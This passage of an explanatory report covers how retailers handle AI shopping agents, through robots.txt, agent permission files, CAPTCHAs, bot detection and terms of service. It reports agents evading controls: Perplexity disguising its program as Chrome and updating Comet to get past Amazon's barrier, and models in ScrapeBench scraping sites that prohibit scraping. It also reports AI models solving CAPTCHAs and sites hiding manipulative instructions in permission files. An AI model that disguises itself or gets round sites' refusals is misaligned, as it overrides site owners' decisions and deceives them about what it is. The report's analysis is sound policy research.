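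Walmart reported $4.4 billion in advertising revenue and $29.3 billion in operating income for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. On the same assumption, advertising would account for less than a tenth of its profit. An agent that ignores advertisements therefore threatens much more of Amazon's profit than of Walmart's, although the gap may now be smaller because Walmart's advertising business has been growing quickly.

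Amazon also has less reason to fear that a block will drive customers away. Herrera reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse by late October 2026, and that more than a quarter of its users, or at least about 2.5 million people, shopped with it. Over the previous year, more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping. The two counts cover different places and periods, but they suggest that most Amazon customers had little need for Muse. Someone who wanted a particular stroller and found Muse blocked could open the Amazon app instead.

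Some of those shoppers are new business for Walmart. Muse's average purchase is above $200, according to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. If a parent asks Muse for a stroller and it can't buy from Amazon, Walmart may get an order that would otherwise have gone to its largest online rival. Amazon's block therefore gives Walmart more reason to admit agents.

If Amazon is blocking agents to protect its advertising, it is trying to prevent a loss it expects later. Its advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter of 2026, less than analysts had forecast, according to Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*. But Jassy said that outside agents were not the cause, and at least for Muse the dates support him. Muse came out in early September and Amazon blocked it by about September 20, so it had at most three weeks to affect the quarter.

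Amazon may also have reason to protect its own assistant. Jassy says US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who don't. But people who place large orders may be more likely to use an assistant in the first place, so the comparison can't show how much the assistant adds to their spending.

### Shopify, Etsy and Home Depot

Amazon and Walmart were chosen for their differences, so comparing them can't establish a general rule. Shopify seems to further support the explanation based on profit. It sells software and payment services to merchants, so it benefits when they sell more. It also has little advertising to protect, and it has welcomed outside agents.

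The gains from AI shopping agents are hard to judge so far. *Agentic Commerce and Cart Construction* (Thompson, 2026) relays a statement by Shopify's president that sales through AI agents in its Shop app on Black Friday were about 3.3 times as high as a year earlier. The analyst Eric Seufert called the result disappointing, since there might have been only a few thousand such purchases the year before. The payment company Stripe, which sponsors Thompson's publication, reported that spending through agents on Black Friday was 95% higher than on the previous Friday. Ordinary shopping also jumps on Black Friday, which may explain much of that increase.

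Etsy is harder to explain. It sells advertising to the sellers on its marketplace, so it too has reason to want people browsing its pages. Yet it made a deal with OpenAI for purchases inside ChatGPT at about the same time as Walmart. One explanation consistent with the profit account is that Etsy is much smaller than Amazon and would lose a larger share of its agent orders by refusing them. This is plausible, but nobody outside Etsy knows how many orders it would lose. If *s* can be set high for every company that admits agents and low for every company that blocks them, the account will fit any choice.

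Home Depot fits the profit account less well. It is the largest home improvement chain in the US, and someone who needs plywood this afternoon will probably go there with or without an agent, so profit gives it only a modest reason to accept agents. But its chief information officer told Business Insider that its online shop was willing to accept them if they identified themselves before they started shopping, according to IT之家. That policy is consistent with a company concerned mainly with knowing who is in its shop.

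### Security or profit

Security concerns explain several of these facts at least as well as profit does. They explain why Amazon and Home Depot want agents to identify themselves, and why Walmart lets customers set spending limits. They can also explain why Amazon treats its sellers differently, since Amazon designed the plugin that connects sellers to Claude and can decide what passes through it, but didn't design Muse. Westmoreland says that Seller Assistant's automated tasks, such as restocking and price changes, have full audit trails and limits set by the seller.

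The profit account can also explain the seller plugin. Advertisers aren't paying to reach a merchant who is checking stock levels, so Amazon loses little if the merchant does this in Claude. The merchant may even sell more and buy more advertising. The plugin therefore doesn't show which motive matters more, but it does make it harder to argue that Amazon objects to outside AI as such or lacks the skill to build a limited connection.

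Security explains Amazon's and Walmart's opposite choices less well than advertising does. Stolen accounts and mistaken orders threaten both companies, whereas the difference in their advertising income is large and easy to see. Amazon might be a more attractive target, or Walmart might be taking a risk it will regret, but there is no good public evidence for either.

Security also doesn't explain why Amazon told ChatGPT-User to stay away. The program doesn't log in to customers' accounts, so it can't spend their money. Amazon may have wanted to keep rivals from collecting its prices, or to save the cost of serving the traffic, but those are commercial reasons too.

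Security is a good reason for Amazon to refuse agents that hide what they are, but a much weaker reason to refuse agents that are willing to identify themselves and accept limits. Profit better explains why Amazon offers these agents no access. This is an inference from Amazon's conduct, since no internal document on its motives is public, and the company may sincerely care about both security and profit.

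If Amazon starts to admit outside agents, the order in which it opens up would indicate whether it worries more about security or advertising. A company worried mainly about security would open search first, because searching for a new coffee machine requires no login and puts no money at risk, while reordering the usual deodorant involves a saved card and a home address. A company worried mainly about advertising would open reordering first, because advertisers most want to reach shoppers during a search, and there is little advertising to lose once a customer has chosen a brand.

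The terms of a deal would also help show whether Amazon blocks Muse over security or money. Suppose Meta offered to pay for any fraud Muse caused, and to have Muse identify itself on every visit and ask the customer to approve each order. If Amazon accepted, security was probably its main concern. If it insisted on a share of Meta's income or on sponsored products in Muse's answers, its objection was at least partly about money.

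Jassy said in November that every retailer should have the right to decide how it deals with AI agents. Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, shops on other companies' sites. Even without a deal, those companies can test whether Amazon respects that right by seeing whether the agent identifies itself and leaves when asked.

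## Robots.txt and other published permissions

A robots.txt file is the oldest way for a website to ask automated visitors to stay away. Martijn Koster devised it in 1994, when the automated visitors that worried site owners were mostly crawlers. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) made it a formal internet standard, RFC 9309.

### How the file works

The site owner puts a plain text file named robots.txt at the top level of the site. It consists of groups, each of which names a visitor and lists the parts of the site that the visitor may or may not fetch. Suppose the supermarket wants to appear in ChatGPT's search results but doesn't want ChatGPT to fetch its pages whenever a user asks a question. It could write this:

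```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
Disallow: /account/

User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
```

A crawler that follows the standard downloads this file and looks for its own name. OAI-SearchBot follows the first group. Both lines in that group match an account page, and the longer match applies, so the crawler skips the account pages and may fetch the rest. In ChatGPT-User's group, the single slash matches every address on the site. All other crawlers follow the group marked with an asterisk. A crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group, so the account line has to appear twice.

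A robots.txt file cannot stop a visitor that ignores it. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and tell site owners to protect sensitive pages by other means, such as a login. Listing a private page in robots.txt also reveals its address to anyone who reads the file.

Few site owners write anything as precise as this example. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64.1% of the files in its sample had only rules that applied to all visitors. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) examined 11,100 landing pages and found that 12.7% of sites refused AI crawlers by name, 27.2% refused all bots, and 1.8% expressly allowed AI crawlers. Many refusals are therefore weak evidence of whether the owner would mind a customer's agent.

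### Whether a user's request counts as crawling

RFC 9309 applies to crawlers, which it describes as automated clients, and gives the example of a search engine following links from page to page. It has no rule for a program that fetches one page because a person has just asked a question. This gap has become important because such fetches grew more than fifteenfold on Cloudflare's network during 2025, according to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026).

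OpenAI and Google both treat fetches that users trigger as largely outside robots.txt. OpenAI's documentation used to apply the file to ChatGPT-User as well as to its crawlers, but the company removed that wording in December 2025, as PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports. Anthropic says that its bots respect robots.txt and makes no exception for user-triggered fetches. Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* lists ChatGPT-User among the crawlers that site owners can instruct through the file.

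The dispute became public in August 2025, when Cloudflare accused Perplexity of evading robots.txt. Cloudflare had set up new websites with robots.txt files that disallowed all bots, then asked Perplexity about them and received answers based on their content. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's named programs, requests arrived from a program posing as Chrome on a Mac. Perplexity replied that it fetched pages at its users' request, which was not crawling, and that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. But even if fetching a page for a user isn't crawling, that doesn't justify disguising the program that fetches it.

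The argument for exempting agents from robots.txt is that a person's browser doesn't consult it either. Pattison and colleagues argue that people entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. On this view, the supermarket has no more reason to refuse the woman's agent than her browser.

The comparison with a browser is weaker for ChatGPT-User than for an agent working in her account. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another. OpenAI reused its copies for about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI could keep giving outdated answers for a day or more. So a page fetched for one person can be used to answer many people, much like a crawler's copy, though the supermarket's log would show only one visit.

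### Amazon's refusal of OpenAI's programs

Amazon changed its robots.txt in 2025 to disallow several OpenAI programs, including those used for model training, search and live browsing. OpenAI was about to launch Shopping Research, a ChatGPT tool it later scrapped. Isa Fulford, who led the team behind ChatGPT's agents, told reporters that OpenAI's products would not visit sites that disallowed them, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT shopping tool promises ‘in-depth’ research*.

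Because of the refusal, ChatGPT offered laptops from other retailers when a tester asked for laptops under $1,000 on Amazon, and it suggested checking whether Amazon had them. The analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas thought this did OpenAI little harm, since other shops sell nearly everything that Amazon does. If so, OpenAI had little to lose by complying with Amazon's request at the time. Within weeks, OpenAI had dropped its written commitment for ChatGPT-User.

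### Who follows the rules

Compliance with robots.txt depends on the bot and the rule. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of rule: a delay between requests, a restriction to certain addresses, and a ban from the whole site. In the table, 1 means full compliance.

| Program | Wait between requests | Keep to certain addresses | Stay out |
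|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| GPTBot | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PerplexityBot | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

These scores are rough. The comparison included bots with as few as five visits under each rule, and an impostor could have lowered PerplexityBot's score by using its name. ChatGPT-User received its perfect score before OpenAI changed its policy.

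In a newer study, run between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues asked AI services about pages on two websites they had built, with a tag in each address to show which service had requested it. Anthropic's Claude-User had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. ChatGPT-User never requested the file. xAI's requests looked like those of ordinary browsers and came from more than a thousand networks, so the researchers could not have recognized an xAI request for robots.txt. The file on both sites allowed all programs, so the study shows which services read it but not which would have obeyed a refusal. But a program that never reads the file can't follow it unless it gets the rules some other way.

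Leaving the decision to the AI model works badly. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) gave six models a page-fetching tool and told them to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping. Five of the models almost never held back, and Grok 4.2 held back 11% of the time. When the researchers pasted the site's robots.txt and terms into the instructions, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied more than 70% of the time. In a comparison, 180 people complied about as often as the models.

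*ScrapeBench* offers less evidence about robots.txt than those numbers suggest. Of the 1,626 sites, 1,024 prohibited scraping only in their terms of service. The paper also counted a robots.txt file as a prohibition if the file refused any AI crawler by name, although a line refusing ClaudeBot doesn't clearly apply to an agent built on another company's model.

Anthropic's Claude-User reads robots.txt almost every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 with a bare fetching tool rarely avoided disallowed pages unless someone reminded it of the rules. Developers who want an agent to comply should build the check into the software that fetches pages.

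### What a refusal costs the site

A site that refuses AI companies' programs may lose human visitors too. OpenAI leaves sites that refuse OAI-SearchBot out of ChatGPT's search answers, although it may still show a link to them. The best estimate of this loss comes from Zhao and Berman (2025), who studied 30 newspaper websites in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*. Many of these sites began refusing AI crawlers in robots.txt at different times from mid-2023. Zhao and Berman compared each site's traffic after it began refusing crawlers with traffic at sites that had not done so by then.

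Zhao and Berman found that weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of sites refusing bots. A panel that recorded only human browsing showed a drop of similar size, so the loss of bot visits probably doesn't explain the whole decline, but the panel was small and its estimate could be due to chance. When Zhao and Berman assigned false refusal dates at random, they found no comparable pattern.

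They suggest that chatbots mentioned the newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. The timing does not fit this explanation well, since blocking a crawler from collecting training data could hardly change existing models' answers within six weeks. The estimated loss was also no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and smaller publishers showed no sign of one. All the data come from before May 2024, when few readers arrived from chatbots.

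A shop might lose more than a newspaper by blocking AI crawlers, because an AI's recommendation can bring it an order. Fewer than 10% of the top retailers in Zhao and Berman's data refused AI crawlers, compared with about three quarters of the newspapers. This fits the profit formula, in which a site that earns its money from advertising has the least to gain from agents.

### "May compare, may not buy"

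Suppose the supermarket is happy for agents to compare its prices but wants people to place their own orders. It can only approximate this policy in robots.txt. The rule "Disallow: /checkout/" covers fetching an address, but a browser agent buys by pressing a button, and many sites let customers buy directly from the product page. The supermarket also can't use the file to allow a purchase on condition that the customer approves it. And the woman's browser agent may well present itself as Chrome, which would leave the supermarket with no agent name to put in the file.

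Marro and colleagues propose a second file, agent-permissions.json, for rules about actions. Each rule combines an action, a part of the page, and permission or refusal. The supermarket's policy might include these two rules:

```
{"verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true}
{"verb": "click_element", "selector": "#place-order", "allowed": false}
```

The asterisk covers everything on the page, and "#place-order" selects the order button. The site could instead allow the click only if a person confirms it, or limit an agent to ten clicks an hour. The software operating the browser can check these rules before every click, so a compliant agent can't press the button even if its model outputs that action.

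For anything that doesn't correspond to a button, the site can write guidelines in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users. The model has to interpret these, so they are less reliable. A dishonest site can also hide instructions in them to manipulate the agent, and Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted. The file can also point agents to an official channel if the site has one.

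Marro and colleagues expect shops, booking services and government portals to benefit most, since they gain when an agent completes its task. Developers would benefit if sites stopped sending CAPTCHAs to compliant agents. But a site can do this only if it can tell which agents comply, and the permissions file doesn't identify them. Signed agent identities could help.

### Preferences about AI training

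The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has a working group on AI preferences. Its work concerns what happens to a page after someone fetches it. The group's draft *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) lets a site put "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" in robots.txt or send it with each page, to ask that nobody train AI on the content.

On October 30, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a different signal for the same purpose. Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that it comes from a draft Anthropic's Kevin Kelley submitted to the group that day. A site adds a robots.txt group for an invented visitor called "__usage_ai-training", with ordinary allow and disallow lines. A newspaper could then refuse training in one place and still allow it for its press releases. The asterisk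 group doesn't apply to this invented visitor, so a site that already refuses all bots still has to add the new group.

Publishers gain the most from this, because they no longer have to track every company's training crawler. But support is voluntary, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were not yet following the signal when they announced it. In *One Signal, Three Decisions*, Phillips (2026) says Microsoft plans to start on February 1, 2027, and Google early that year. Phillips adds that a publisher who refuses training may also disappear from the pages Gemini uses to support its answers, unless the publisher sets a separate Google rule. Neither signal covers the woman's grocery order, because a supermarket that forbids training on its pages has still not said whether her agent may place one.

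### When ignoring the file pays

Search engines had good reasons to respect robots.txt. They needed websites' cooperation, and one missing page among billions hardly affected their results. Training crawlers are in a similar position, which may be why four competitors could agree on a training signal.

A refusal harms a user-authorized agent much more. If the woman asks for groceries from her usual supermarket and the site refuses agents, an obedient agent can't complete the errand. If one shop in five refused, an agent that complied would fail a fifth of its users' errands, while a rival that ignored the file would complete them and gain customers. Even a developer who would prefer that every agent complied has reason to ignore the file if its rivals do.

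Marro and colleagues acknowledge that a permissions file can't align the interests of sites and agents by itself. It works when agents gain something by following it, such as reliable access, or when ignoring it leads to a block or a lawsuit. Otherwise, sites that care about the outcome have to enforce their refusals. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), one large network already does this by default for new domains, blocking programs it classifies as agents from pages with advertisements.

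## CAPTCHAs and bot detection

A site must recognize unwanted visitors before it can block them. Bot detection uses technical evidence to estimate whether a visit comes from software, while a CAPTCHA gives the visitor a puzzle. According to Rijo's *Explaining CAPTCHA* (2026), the search engine AltaVista used an early CAPTCHA in 1997, putting distorted text in front of its form for submitting web addresses.

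CAPTCHAs and bot detection are meant to distinguish people from programs. For many years, that distinction was a fairly good guide to whether a visitor was welcome, but it is much less useful when the program is an AI agent running an errand for a person, such as buying groceries.

### How a visit gets a score

Detection systems rely on four main kinds of evidence. The network address may belong to a home or a data center, and may have a history of abuse. The browser reveals details such as fonts and screen size. The request rate can rule out a human visitor if it is too high, such as forty pages a second. Systems also check behavior, including mouse movements, scrolling and typing.

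Cloudflare combines evidence of this kind into a score from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, one part of the system compares each request with known malicious software. A machine-learning model, trained on traffic from across Cloudflare's network, estimates how likely the visitor is to be human. A script can also check whether software is controlling the browser. Requests that score below 30 count as automated or probably automated. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 works similarly, with scores from 0.0 to 1.0, and Rijo reports that most sites use 0.5 as the cut-off.

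The site decides what to do with the score. Cloudflare's *Bot management* lists the options as allowing the visit, limiting its rate, challenging it or blocking it. The supermarket might admit visits that score 30 or more, send a CAPTCHA to those between 2 and 29, and block those that score 1. Cloudflare warns that scores can shift as it retrains its model, so the woman's agent could get in on Monday and face a CAPTCHA on Friday even if neither the agent nor the supermarket's rules had changed.

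Behavior can be the best evidence that a visitor is an AI agent. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish seven agents from each other and from 56 students. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 with browser characteristics alone and 0.999 with behavior alone. Some agents pasted whole phrases or typed with only a few milliseconds between keystrokes, while the students typed more slowly and much less evenly. But the classifier was tested on the same seven agents it was trained on, and future agents may behave more like people.

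In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, five commercial detectors caught between 33% and 87% of automated sessions, and Roundtable's own product came first. The company didn't measure how many people each detector would have flagged by mistake, so a detector that flagged everybody would have scored 100%.

### What a CAPTCHA costs each side

A CAPTCHA is worth using if it burdens abusers more than customers. Suppose a spammer earns 5 cents from each fake account, and each attempt at the CAPTCHA costs 1 cent. If the spammer's software passes one time in ten, an account costs 10 cents on average and the spammer loses money. If it passes half the time, an account costs 2 cents and the spammer makes a profit.

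cost per fake account = cost per attempt / pass rate

In this example, the test stops working once software passes more than 20% of the time, even if people are still far better at it.

A CAPTCHA still drives away some customers, whether or not it stops any spam. If 10,000 people try to sign up each month and 2% give up at the CAPTCHA, the shop loses 200 customers a month. A harder puzzle might stop the spammer again, but more customers would give up too. A shop can also lose its Google ads if a CAPTCHA blocks programs from crawling the pages the ads lead to, because Google requires that those pages be crawlable.

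Rijo argues that solving a CAPTCHA now costs a trivial amount compared with the resale value of a scalped ticket. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) therefore advises sites to measure human effort and automated success together, and to retire a type of test when the margin between humans and bots shrinks.

Sites can also make checks less of a burden on people. Cloudflare's Turnstile, introduced in 2022, mostly replaces puzzles with background checks. Cloudflare reported that the average time in a challenge fell from 32 seconds to about one. Another tool, Anubis, has the visitor's browser do a calculation before the page loads. One shopper would hardly notice, but the calculations add up for an operator who opens thousands of sessions. Anubis suits a site whose owner worries mainly about server load and doesn't mind whether visitors are human.

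### How often people and AI models pass

By 2023, software was better than people at solving distorted-text CAPTCHAs, the oldest kind. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs. People read distorted text correctly 50% to 84% of the time, while automated solvers came close to 100%, according to Rijo. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) followed more than 3,600 users of reCAPTCHAv2 over 13 months and concluded that sites should stop using it.

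Interactive puzzles, such as rotating an object or clicking icons in order, restored people's lead over AI for a while. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved 93.3% of them and every model did far worse. The gap has since narrowed. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty kinds of puzzle. People solved 94.1%, three commercial models between 49.4% and 69.2%, and a small model trained on such puzzles 71.7%. In *Robot Visions* (2026), AI passed Google's live reCAPTCHA in 92.6% of sessions. These AI success rates are all far above the 20% at which the spammer in the example starts to make money.

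A site can also check how a visitor reached the answer. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested models on interactive puzzles in two versions. One accepted any correct answer, while the other also required clicks and drags consistent with solving the puzzle properly. The table covers the eight kinds of puzzle that had both versions.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and valid process |
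|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |

New puzzle designs can also help. People passed the puzzles in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) 98.8% of the time, and all the agents did much worse. But newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the results may already be out of date.

Strong models still sometimes get stuck on easy puzzles. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, describes a transcript from an Anthropic report in which a Claude model had to find the shape that didn't match the others. The model is so capable that Anthropic restricts access to it, but it went over the same images for so long that the test expired.

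Roundtable found that many agents refused to attempt CAPTCHAs, although most could easily solve the ones they did attempt. A CAPTCHA may therefore stop a well-behaved agent and let a scalper's program through.

### When most refusals hit customers

When few visits are abusive, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the visitors it refuses, which is known as the base-rate problem. Roundtable's *Invisible, continuous verification* reports a detection rate of 98.8% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, or one legitimate user in 500. These figures come from the company's own benchmark, so they may be optimistic.

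Suppose the supermarket gets 100,000 visits a week, each from a person or an abusive program, and blocks every visit that such a detector flags. The table compares a quiet week, when 0.1% of visits are abusive, with a week when half of them are.

| | Quiet week | Week of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive visits | 100 | 50,000 |
| Abusive visits refused | 99 | 49,400 |
| Visits by people | 99,900 | 50,000 |
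| People refused | 200 | 100 |
| People as a share of all refusals | 67% | 0.2% |

If *p* is the abusive share of visits, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then:

share of refusals that are mistakes = (1 − p)·f / [(1 − p)·f + p·d]

The detector is equally accurate in both weeks, but two thirds of its refusals in the quiet week are mistakes.

The filter could still be worth having. If each of the 200 people would have placed an order with a $4 margin, the supermarket loses $800. The filter pays for itself if the 99 abusive visits would have cost more than about $8 each. Stolen accounts could easily cost that much, but programs that copy prices probably wouldn't. The supermarket could send a CAPTCHA instead of refusing these visits. If 94% of the 200 people passed, it would turn away only 12 of them, but some abusive programs would pass too.

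Customers' agents make the problem much worse. Suppose 2,000 of the legitimate visits in the quiet week come from these agents, and the detector catches them as reliably as any other program. It refuses 1,976 agents, 196 people and 99 abusive programs, so fewer than one refusal in twenty stops abuse. Better detection wouldn't solve this, because a perfect detector of software would refuse all 2,000 agents. Some of the customers would come back and shop by hand, so the supermarket wouldn't lose all of their orders, but it would have made shopping harder for all of them.

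According to HUMAN Security data summarized in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, agent traffic grew enormously in 2025 but remained a tiny percentage of all AI-driven traffic and of all web traffic. The real share is hard to know and may be higher, because detectors can measure only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature (Fortune, 2026).

### Which agent, acting for whom?

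An agent working in a user's own browser and account has the user's IP address and login, so most of the evidence that detectors use points to the user. The browser's fingerprint may not reveal the agent either. Three of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested could produce identical fingerprints, which mostly reflected the computer the agents ran on.

Even if an AI agent's behavior reveals that it is a program, a website may not be able to classify the whole visit as human or automated. A shopper might browse for ten minutes, let the agent fill the cart, and then pay for the order herself.

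To decide whether to admit a program, a supermarket needs to know which agent it is and whom it is acting for. Correctly detecting that a visitor is a program doesn't help much with that decision. PPC Land, reporting on HUMAN Security's data, describes the behavior of shoppers' agents as mechanically indistinguishable from that of automated attacks.

Google has started to build its detection product around those questions. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes a system that assesses people, bots and AI agents, and is meant to connect agents with the people behind them. A site can set rules based on the risk score, the type of automation and the agent's identity, and can vary them between stages of a visit. The supermarket could let a known agent fill a cart but apply stricter rules to a new delivery address.

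For suspicious activity, Google offers a QR-code challenge that calls for a person to take part. The challenge could block a program that is working alone, but it doesn't by itself prove that the account's owner agreed to a purchase. A signed agent identity and a credential linked to the owner's account would be better evidence of consent.

### The case for strong filters

Some programs will identify themselves falsely, so platforms still need ways to detect them. When a concert goes on sale, a scalper's programs can take hundreds of seats before most fans have chosen one. Even a test that the programs eventually pass could give fans time to buy. hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, argues that they remain useful because they raise attackers' costs and slow attacks.

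Account theft can do more lasting damage. Attackers use programs to try stolen passwords on many sites, and a password that works may give them a saved card and a home address. Zhen reports that Google's system reduced account takeovers by 51% on average, though this is Google's own figure for a product it sells. One fake review does little harm, but a program that opens a thousand accounts to post them can make a bad product look popular.

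Agents acting for real customers can also burden platforms. Pattison and colleagues say platforms have told them that an agent answering one query may generate twenty times as much traffic as a human user. They accept server load, fraud and abuse as legitimate reasons for restrictions.

These harms justify stricter filters on some pages than on others. A supermarket has good reason to be strict at login and payment, where attacks are more likely and a mistake can be expensive, but much less reason to be strict with someone reading the price of rice.

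### Accessibility and covert blocking

Visual CAPTCHAs shut out many people with visual impairments, so sites offer audio versions, but these can be hard for people and easy for software. *When Being Wrong Is Right* (Bao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine older audio designs on 50 people and seven AI models. People's pass rates ranged from 6% to 96%, and the best machine attack on each design succeeded between 45% and 100% of the time. One design asked listeners to pick out real words from similar-sounding nonsense. People passed it 38% of the time, while the best attack succeeded 62% of the time.

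Bao and colleagues propose tests that exploit the limits of human hearing. One plays ten sounds, some too low or too quiet for most people to notice, and the user must report how many they heard. The correct answer is the number people usually hear, so a program that detects every sound fails. When the researchers combined this with a second test, people passed 76% of the time and AI models at most 3%, but a typical person needed 82 seconds. The participants were native English speakers from an online panel, so people with hearing loss might do much worse.

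Bot filters may also affect disabled people who rely on an agent. Someone who finds a shop's website hard to use has more reason than most to shop through an agent, and loses more if the shop blocks it.

Pattison and colleagues object to covert blocking, in which a platform secretly blocks an agent or makes its access worse instead of openly refusing it. The supermarket might return empty search results to the woman's agent, which then tells her that the shop is out of rice. She may blame the agent, or buy her rice elsewhere even though the supermarket has it. Because she doesn't know about the block, she can't complain about it or choose a shop that accepts her agent.

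Platforms have a reason to keep their detection methods secret, since explaining how they identified a program would help attackers avoid detection. But the supermarket could still tell the woman that it had refused her agent, and give her a way to appeal or finish the order herself.

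## Terms of service and the courts

When bot detection misses an agent, a platform can rely on its terms of service, the contract a customer accepts by opening an account or using the site. A breach gives the platform grounds to close the account or sue. Until August 2026, US platforms also had good reason to think they could use a federal anti-hacking law against the company behind the agent. That month, Amazon lost to Perplexity on appeal, which made contracts much more important.

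### What the clauses forbid

The oldest clauses ban automated access and were mostly written with crawlers in mind. *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) quotes Amazon's general terms, which prohibit "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools." That wording clearly covers a program that copies prices. It is less clear whether it covers an agent that buys a coffee machine for the account holder, since buying isn't gathering data.

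eBay has dealt with this gap. From February 20, 2026, its ban on "automated means" expressly included "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any process that tries to place orders without human review, according to Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*. An agent that asks the customer before paying might avoid the last of these descriptions, but it is probably still a buy-for-me agent. The ban doesn't apply to anyone who has eBay's express permission in advance. eBay revised the agreement again in June, and the summary by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks such documents, mentions arbitration and class actions but not agents.

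Amazon now has separate Agent Terms. As reproduced by ConductAtlas, they require an agent to identify itself in every request and to stay away if Amazon has asked it to. Amazon can block an agent that breaks these rules and close the accounts of customers who let it in. On paper, agents that identify themselves can use Amazon unless it objects, while eBay requires them to get permission first. The difference matters little in practice, because Amazon has yet to let shoppers' agents in.

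Facebook's terms, effective January 2025, ban automated access without permission, whether or not the visitor is logged in. They also forbid users to share their passwords or give anyone else access to their accounts. A user who types her password into an AI company's website breaks that rule. If an agent works in a browser where she has already logged in, its developer may never see the password, but Facebook could still argue that she has given someone else access.

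Bans on password sharing protect customers from theft and tie each account to one responsible person. But if a platform offers no delegated credential, these bans can leave its customers with no permitted way to use an agent that needs a login.

A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), anyone who uses the site agrees to the terms on behalf of everyone else who uses the account, so a customer would find it hard to argue that she isn't responsible for what her agent does. But the agent's developer may never have accepted the terms, which is one reason platforms have looked for laws that apply without an agreement.

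### Rules from earlier cases

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered an auction aggregator to stop crawling eBay. The court relied on trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with other people's movable property, in this case eBay's servers. The crawler used little of their capacity, but the court worried about the effect if others did the same. California's supreme court narrowed the rule in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) by requiring actual or threatened harm to the computer system.

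Most later cases depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against accessing computers without authorization. It is a criminal statute that also lets victims sue. Power Ventures, a company that brought people's social accounts together on one site, had accessed Facebook with those people's permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had told the company to stay out.

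*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who took money to search a license-plate database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. On this view, authorization depends on whether a person may access the information, not on why they do. So a customer who breaks a site's rules for using pages that are open to her probably isn't committing a computer crime.

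In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public pages was probably not access without authorization. But the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

Contracts have limits too. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a court found that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. The Facebook terms that took effect a year later do apply to logged-out visitors, probably because of that decision.

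*Power Ventures* was Amazon's best precedent. Perplexity, too, was acting with its users' permission after the platform had refused.

### Amazon sues Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a browser with an optional AI agent, which the courts call the Assistant. PPC Land reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, and on October 31 its lawyers demanded that Perplexity stop covertly sending agents into Amazon's store.

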